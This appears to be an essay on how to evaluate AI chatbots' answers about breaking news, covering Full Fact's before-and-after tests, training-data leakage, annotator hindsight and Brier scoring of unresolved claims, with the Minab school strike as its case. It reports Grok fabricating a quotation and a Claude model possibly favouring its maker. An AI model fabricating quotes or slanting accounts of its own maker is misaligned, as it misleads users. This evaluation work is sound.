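Full Fact already does something like the repeated test when it questions chatbots before and after publishing its fact checks. In one case Grok dropped a quotation it had invented for Zohran Mamdani, then claimed he wasn't the mayor of New York. An evaluator who checked only whether the first error was gone would have recorded an improvement.

Full Fact doesn't keep the pages fixed, so an answer could improve because of Full Fact's article, another new page or chance. Asking each question several times before and after publication would show how much of the change was random.

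OpenAI also objected that Full Fact had used its developer interface instead of the ordinary ChatGPT app, and had given the models links to social media posts rather than the images or videos. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that the claims "were consistently debunked" when it tried them on the Gemini website. The first two points are fair, and an evaluator should test the product people use and record its version. Google's retest is weaker evidence because it took place after Full Fact had contacted the company, when many of the fact checks were probably already online. It therefore doesn't show what a user would have read on the first day.

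Full Fact says it is developing a benchmark because no independent body systematically evaluates whether AI services are accurate, transparent, timely, consistent or responsible. Its transparency criterion could include whether a service tells users if a claim is settled or still open. But fact-checkers mostly have answers for claims they could settle, so the benchmark would need a separate category for claims that were still open when users asked about them.

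### When the model already knows the outcome

If a model was trained in late 2026, its training data probably includes reports that UN investigators blamed the United States for Minab. When an evaluator gives it pages from 3 March, it may favour the right explanation because of those later reports. This would unfairly improve its Brier score. It could also make the model's wording firmer than the March pages justify. Annotators would correctly mark that as overstatement, even though a model trained without the later reports might not have made the error.

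Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't reliably work. The evaluator can look for leaks by asking about the event without supplying any pages, or by changing a minor detail in the saved pages. If the evaluator changes the number injured at al-Ahli from 342 to 324 and the summary still gives 342, the model has used its memory. Even if the model passes this check, its memory may still subtly influence which side it treats as credible.

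Testing on new events is much safer. The evaluator saves the pages and the models' answers within hours, has annotators label the claims that week, and waits for investigators' findings before scoring any probabilities. But a company may have replaced the model by the time the last results arrive. Status scores don't have this problem, because they are ready within days.

Hindsight can also affect annotators. Someone who labels the first al-Ahli pages today may have read later investigations, and may find it hard to see the early accusation as an open question. Requiring annotators to point to the sentence that supports each label would help.

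### Minab and claims that stay open

The Pentagon had still not published its findings on Minab by 26 November 2026, nine months after the strike, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, acknowledged that the military's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, Shalev reports. US lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials intended to withhold them until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026).

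The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran announced on 17 September that it had "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States was behind the strike and that the strike was a war crime. The mission had applied the same standard of proof, which is usual for UN investigators, in an earlier report. Its members, who are independent experts and not UN staff, found that the attack had killed more than 150 people, including about 120 children, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

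Whether "The United States struck the school" can be scored therefore depends on whose findings the evaluator accepts. Suppose a model gave the claim a probability of 80% on 5 March. If the evaluator's rule accepts a UN investigation's finding, the claim was resolved as true in September and adds 0.04 to the sum of squared errors. If the rule requires published findings from the Pentagon, the evaluator can't score the claim yet. The evaluator has to write this rule before the test begins, because choosing it later would let them favour a particular model. The rule should name several acceptable bodies, so that a government can't keep a claim open by withholding its own report.

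| Claim about Minab | Status in early March | Status in late November | What could still change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States struck the school | Reported (Iran blames the US and Israel) | Confirmed to the UN mission's standard of proof | The Pentagon's findings |
| More than 150 people died | Reported | Confirmed to the same standard | Little |
| Exactly 156 people died | Reported figures vary | Reported; another count gives 157 | A published list of names that both counts could be checked against |
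| Reliance on AI contributed to the strike | No official finding | Reported (US officials cited in the press) | The Pentagon's findings |

The last claim may take longest to settle. O'Connor writes that media reports citing US officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, puts more weight on old databases. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool wasn't linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Both accounts could be right, since software that draws on a faulty database will suggest faulty targets faster. The Decoder also reports that the targeting system included Anthropic's Claude. A Claude model that summarizes this dispute is describing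 a claim about its own maker's product, so an evaluator should compare its wording with that of other companies' models.

Dropping unresolved claims would bias the results, because the remaining claims are mostly the easy ones. An evaluator can instead calculate the best and worst possible scores. Suppose a model gives 70% to each of ten claims, and five prove true, two prove false and three remain unresolved. Its Brier score, where lower is better, is about 0.20 on the seven resolved claims. Its score on all ten would be 0.17 if the other three proved true and 0.29 if they proved false. Publishing that range shows how much the result depends on the unresolved claims.

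We can test whether a model describes the status of a claim correctly before we know whether the claim is true. In a December 2026 summary of the Minab strike, "Officials cited in press reports say that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike, but the Pentagon has not published its findings" describes the status correctly. "AI caused the Minab strike" overstates what was established at that time, even if the Pentagon later publishes a report that agrees.
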